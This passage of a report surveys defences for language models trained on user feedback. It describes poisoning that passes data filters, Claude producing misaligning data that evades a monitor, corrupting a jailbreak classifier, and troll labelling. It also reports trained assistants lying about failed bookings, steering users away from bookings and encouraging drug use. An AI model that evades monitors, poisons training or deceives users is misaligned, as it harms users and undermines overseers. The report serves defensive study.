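The formula helps explain the failure. If an update makes one of the 100 answers much more likely and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the score is 0.1 however large the change, because the average and the standard deviation grow in proportion. The attack mainly increased compliance with the request it was building towards, so a test for consistent change across 100 requests was poorly suited to detecting it.

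The researchers also scored each update separately and used the highest score in each session. At the same threshold, this version flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of ordinary ones. After they raised the threshold to limit false alarms to about 5%, it caught 6 of 50 new attack sessions and wrongly flagged 5 of 200 new ordinary ones.

### Training data that passes inspection

Screening also fails when no single example looks suspicious. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models on short answers to everyday questions. The data appeared to teach only brevity, but it also made the models favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. The attack survived all 11 defences that inspected or altered the data.

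The main filters flagged less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same rate as for clean ones. One filter was a language model that had been told the target and how the attack worked. The same filters caught every poisoned example in a conventional attack that used a conspicuous trigger word. Having another model reword every answer often weakened the hidden preference but did not reliably remove it.

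An ordinary chatbot user would find this attack hard to copy, because the attacker supplied the model's answers and most of the training sets contained only poisoned examples. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the absolute number of malicious documents mattered most. Adding clean data may therefore weaken this kind of attack more than it weakens a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

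In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that, given enough attempts, Claude could write training data that passed a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitors and still made a small research model misaligned.

### Filters that learn from attackers

Attackers change their methods, so some developers keep retraining their filters on new attacks. In a system called Rapid Response, a language model writes variations on each newly discovered jailbreak, and a safety classifier trains on them. Anthropic uses this approach in its safeguards. It gives attackers another way to influence training, because part of the classifier's training data comes from them.

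In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a copy of the system built around an open classifier with 12 billion parameters. They hid instructions in some of the jailbreaks, which corrupted the variations that the language model wrote. Poisoning 1% of the classifier's training data made it flag up to 100% of harmless messages of a chosen kind, such as multiple-choice questions. A different version of the attack made it miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a chosen theme.

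The damage could be limited to one subject. In one test, the classifier flagged 95% of harmless messages that mentioned ChatGPT, but less than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. A developer would take much longer to notice this than a filter that blocked everyone.

An attacker could use such a filter to keep a false claim in a model. If the classifier learned to flag messages about a particular museum, the filter would keep visitors' honest corrections out of the training data, and an earlier falsehood about the museum would stay in the weights. Huang and colleagues did not test this combination.

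### Judging the teacher

A company can also look at who sent a message. A few months before ChatGPT's release, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested whether a user's other contributions could help identify bad feedback. They used labels from about 20 simulated users to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe sentences. In the main test, half the users labelled everything correctly and the other half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

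To find doubtful labels, the researchers divided the data into several parts. They trained a classifier on all but one part, used it to predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeated this for each part. Where a prediction disagreed with a user's label, they could discard that label. They could also discard everything from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, or combine the two methods. The table shows the final classifier's error rate.

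| What the researchers discarded | All users honest | Half reverse most labels | Half label carelessly | Half mark only unsafe text, as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Doubtful labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| All bad labels (perfect knowledge) | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Combining the methods removed most of the damage that trolls caused by reversing labels, but 46% of the labels it discarded were good. When every user was honest, it raised the error rate by only one percentage point.

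The last group of trolls wrote unsafe sentences in subtle language and marked them all as safe. None of the methods did better than ordinary training against them. Ju and colleagues suggest that the data contained no correctly labelled sentences of this kind, so the comparison classifier could not learn that the trolls were wrong. A lie about an obscure museum is hard to detect for the same reason if nobody else mentions the museum.

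Another of their methods gives each label a score instead of applying separate rules to labels and users:

score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

Trust in a label is the probability that the comparison classifier assigns to that label, and α sets how much the individual label counts. On 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3, a version of this score based on message quality worked better for detecting poor messages than judging each message alone.

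Suppose a company used the formula for facts with α = 0.5, and a false closing day had a trust of 0.1. If the user's other statements averaged 0.3, the score would be 0.2. If the user had first built up an average of 0.9, the same lie would score 0.5 and might pass. A museum curator with an equally good record who correctly reported a new closing day would also score 0.5 if the model found it implausible, because the formula treats disagreement with the model as evidence against the user. A liar could also earn a good record first under Cai and Li's later method, which scores users' attentiveness.

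### Judging the lesson

Before training, a program could pick out the factual claims in users' messages, look for independent sources and discard the claims that the sources contradict. This would avoid having to guess whether the user is honest.

Suppose 750 of 1,000 corrections are true and 250 are false. A checker that rejects 90% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones would pass 600 true corrections and 25 false ones, reducing the false share from 25% to 4%. But many of the 150 true corrections it rejected would be too recent or too obscure for its sources to cover, and these are the ones users are best placed to teach.

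A checker could set such claims aside as unconfirmed instead of rejecting them, and other users might then help to settle them. Ju and colleagues mention Wikipedia, where volunteer editors deal with vandalism, as a possible model, but they did not test it. Relying on other users would work for claims about a museum with many visitors, but not for claims about one that no other user knows.

Sources cannot settle whether a model should follow a harmful directive, so a developer needs a standard of conduct. Williams and colleagues tested such a check in their study of assistants trained on simulated users' approval. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, stood in for outside annotators and could veto a conversation before it entered the training data. They tried four versions:

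- The judge answered a general question about whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful.
- The judge answered the question with a list of principles to guide it.
- The judge rated the harm from 1 to 5, and the program discarded conversations that scored above 2.
- The program used vetoed replies as examples of what the assistant should not do.

The vetoes often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four was clearly best. In the booking scenario, the veto stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. In one conversation, it encouraged a film fan's worry that a weekend of subtitles would be tiring and suggested starting with a trailer.

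In the therapy-like and political conversations, the judge removed much of the openly harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. Williams and colleagues used a small model from 2024 as their judge, and a current one might catch more of these. The booking problem would be harder to fix with a better judge alone. Advising someone against one booking can be reasonable, so the fault shows only across many conversations. Cursor had the same difficulty with Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits.

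*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes adding principles to the hindsight prompt so that the model judges corrections during the learning step, but this has not been tested. If the principles made the model discount a doubtful correction, its probabilities would change less, and so training would change its weights less. The method needs no second model, but a simple instruction may not be enough, since such an instruction made no measurable difference in Lee's test of how often models gave way.

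### Limiting who receives the lesson

A company that can't tell whether a lesson is true can still limit its scope, for example by keeping it in a personal adapter.

A personal adapter with 40 million weights takes up about 80 megabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing one for each of 100 million users would take about 8 petabytes. Users also wouldn't benefit from each other's corrections, so each would have to correct the same mistake separately.

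Personal adapters don't protect users from their own instructions. In one simulated conversation from Williams and colleagues, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a small amount of heroin before an important restaurant review, and the trained assistant encouraged him. An adapter trained only on this user's approval could learn to keep encouraging him, and it would never receive feedback from more cautious users. Someone who believes a false medical claim could also train an assistant to confirm it. A company would still need to screen for harmful lessons that affect only one person.

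Capping each account's influence would protect a shared model with fewer drawbacks. Hillel and colleagues used 200 poisoned ratings in their main attack. If the company accepted only five ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker would need 40 accounts to submit 200 in one round. The company could also cap each account's influence on each subject, because five ratings out of a million may still be all the feedback about one museum.

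A cap does not stop an honest mistake that many people share, because each of them stays within the limit. A strict cap on each subject would also block true reports of facts that only one user knows. The same problem limits voting and partitioned training.

Delaying training gives evidence time to appear. If the company waits a month before training on the curator's report, the museum may have updated its website by then, and the company may have found some fake user accounts. Meanwhile, visitors get the old opening hours. The delay helps only if a person or program checks the report again before training, because waiting alone does not stop a patient attacker.

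Some developers release a new model to a small group of users first. This can expose a broad change in behaviour but would probably miss a falsehood about one narrow topic. Suppose ten people a day ask about the museum and the developer gives the new model to 1% of users. On average, one person would ask the new model about the museum every ten days, and that person might believe the answer.

### Testing before release

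A regression test compares a new version of a model with the previous one on a fixed set of tasks. Cursor runs these tests before it releases each update to Composer. The tests can show that training has damaged general abilities, but a fixed set is unlikely to include the fact or behaviour that a user has taught the model.

Public tests of sycophancy and toxic language likewise failed to detect the harm when Williams and colleagues trained a model that behaved badly with only 2% of users. The researchers also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations. But the model's scores on the public tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the defence had worked.

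Williams and colleagues recommend examining how the model responds to prompts like those in its training data. For facts learned from users, a company could ask the old and new versions of the model the questions that users' messages had raised, then check only the answers that changed. Reviewers could then skip the many messages that had no visible effect. This test would miss side effects on other subjects, such as the 19th-century persona that one model adopted after training on old bird names.

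Asking a model about itself can also reveal a problem. Draganov and colleagues questioned their poisoned models directly and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the hidden preference appeared only after a trigger.

### Undoing a lesson

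The simplest remedy for a fault is to return to an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works well if the developer notices the fault within days. If the developer has released an update every day for six months since the model learned a lie, returning to the last clean version also discards six months of true corrections.

The company could instead return to that version and repeat the later training without the liar's messages. This keeps most of the true lessons but takes as much computation as the original training. Dividing the data among sub-models, as Levine and Feizi did, would take less. If all of one user's messages went to the same sub-model, the company would have to retrain only that one.

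Retraining requires records that link messages to accounts, and it may leave indirect effects behind. If the model repeated the wrong closing day to other users and some of them clicked thumbs-up, training on those ratings would reinforce the same error even after the original liar's data was removed.

Unlearning tries to remove something specific that a model has learned from its existing weights, without repeating the training. A developer might train the model to give the correct closing day, or edit the weights that seem most responsible for the wrong one. It is hard to tell whether such a change has removed the old information. O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that their models could no longer answer questions about, and they cite similar results from deliberate edits. Other researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing a question or reading the model's internal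 activity. In another study, disabling fewer than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits.

Traces of deleted information matter less for a false fact than for private information. If an expert can still extract a deleted phone number, the deletion has failed, but a wrong closing day misleads nobody if it appears only in the model's internal activity. Still, users phrase questions in many ways, so a developer would have to test many wordings before treating the error as fixed.

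A company could also add the correct fact to the model's prompt instead of changing its weights. This becomes less reliable if repeated training has damaged the model. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty invented facts with varied examples, then put other invented facts in its prompt and asked questions that required using them. Its accuracy was 73.9%, down from 83.3% before the training.

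### Keeping lessons outside the weights

What an assistant learns from a user is easier to remove if it is stored outside the model's weights. *Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes storing it as separate entries that both the user and the model can change. The model reads from these entries when it answers, and its weights stay fixed during use.

Park and colleagues tested part of this idea on 44 cases from a public set of long-running conversations. In each case, a user had stated something and later replaced it with new information. At each turn, a program selected four stored entries to show the model. They compared removing the outdated entry from a single prompt with marking it as retracted in the store.

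| Result over 44 cases | After deletion from the prompt | After retraction in the store |
|---|---|---|
| Old entry returned at the next turn | 31 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B gave the current information at the next turn | 19 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B gave the current information at the next turn | 23 | 31 |
| Phi-3-mini gave the current information at the next turn | 20 | 29 |

The zero follows from the design, because the program can't select a retracted entry. The 31 is more informative because it shows how often a correction that affects only one prompt wears off. Even with the outdated entry gone, the models did not use their own entries reliably, giving the current information in only 66 to 70% of cases.

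The old entry stays in the store, so a user who retracts something by mistake can restore it. A developer who changes a model's weights has no comparable way to remove and restore one fact without affecting what the model learned later.

This design depends entirely on the person making the edits. In Smith (2026), *Interview with Minji Park*, Park acknowledges that humans make mistakes too and that the team did not test the system with live users. Park and colleagues also warn that personalisation can adapt to a user's harmful behaviour.

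If a company shared one store among all users, its staff could correct an answer for everyone by changing a single entry. They would still have to decide which users to believe before adding anything to the store.

### Matching defences to problems

The table assumes that, without the defence, a lesson would reach every user through shared weights. The entries for claim checking, caps and delay are based on reasoning about how those defences work, while several of the others come from the tests described above.

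| Defence | Deliberate lie | Honest mistake | Harmful directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | Misses polite falsehoods | Misses it | Catches openly harmful wording |
| Judging the user's record | Catches frequent liars, but not someone who first earns trust | Catches careless users, but may reject people with new information | Catches repeat offenders |
| Checking the claim | Works if the liar doesn't control the evidence | Works if the sources are up to date | Needs a standard of conduct instead |
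| Outside veto on harmful conduct | Little help | Little help | Partial, and the model may learn subtler harm |
| Personal adapter | Protects other users | Protects other users | Leaves the user exposed |
| Cap on each account | Forces the attacker to use more accounts | No help if many people share the mistake | Forces the attacker to use more accounts |
| Delay before training | Helps if new evidence appears | Helps if new evidence appears | Helps only if reviewers use the time |
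| General regression tests | Miss narrow falsehoods | Miss narrow falsehoods | Catch broad changes, but miss behaviour limited to a few users |
| Rollback | Removes it, along with later true lessons | Same | Same, but cannot undo harm already done |
| Editable store | Easy to remove once someone finds it | Easy to correct once someone finds it | Easy to remove, but the user may want to keep it |
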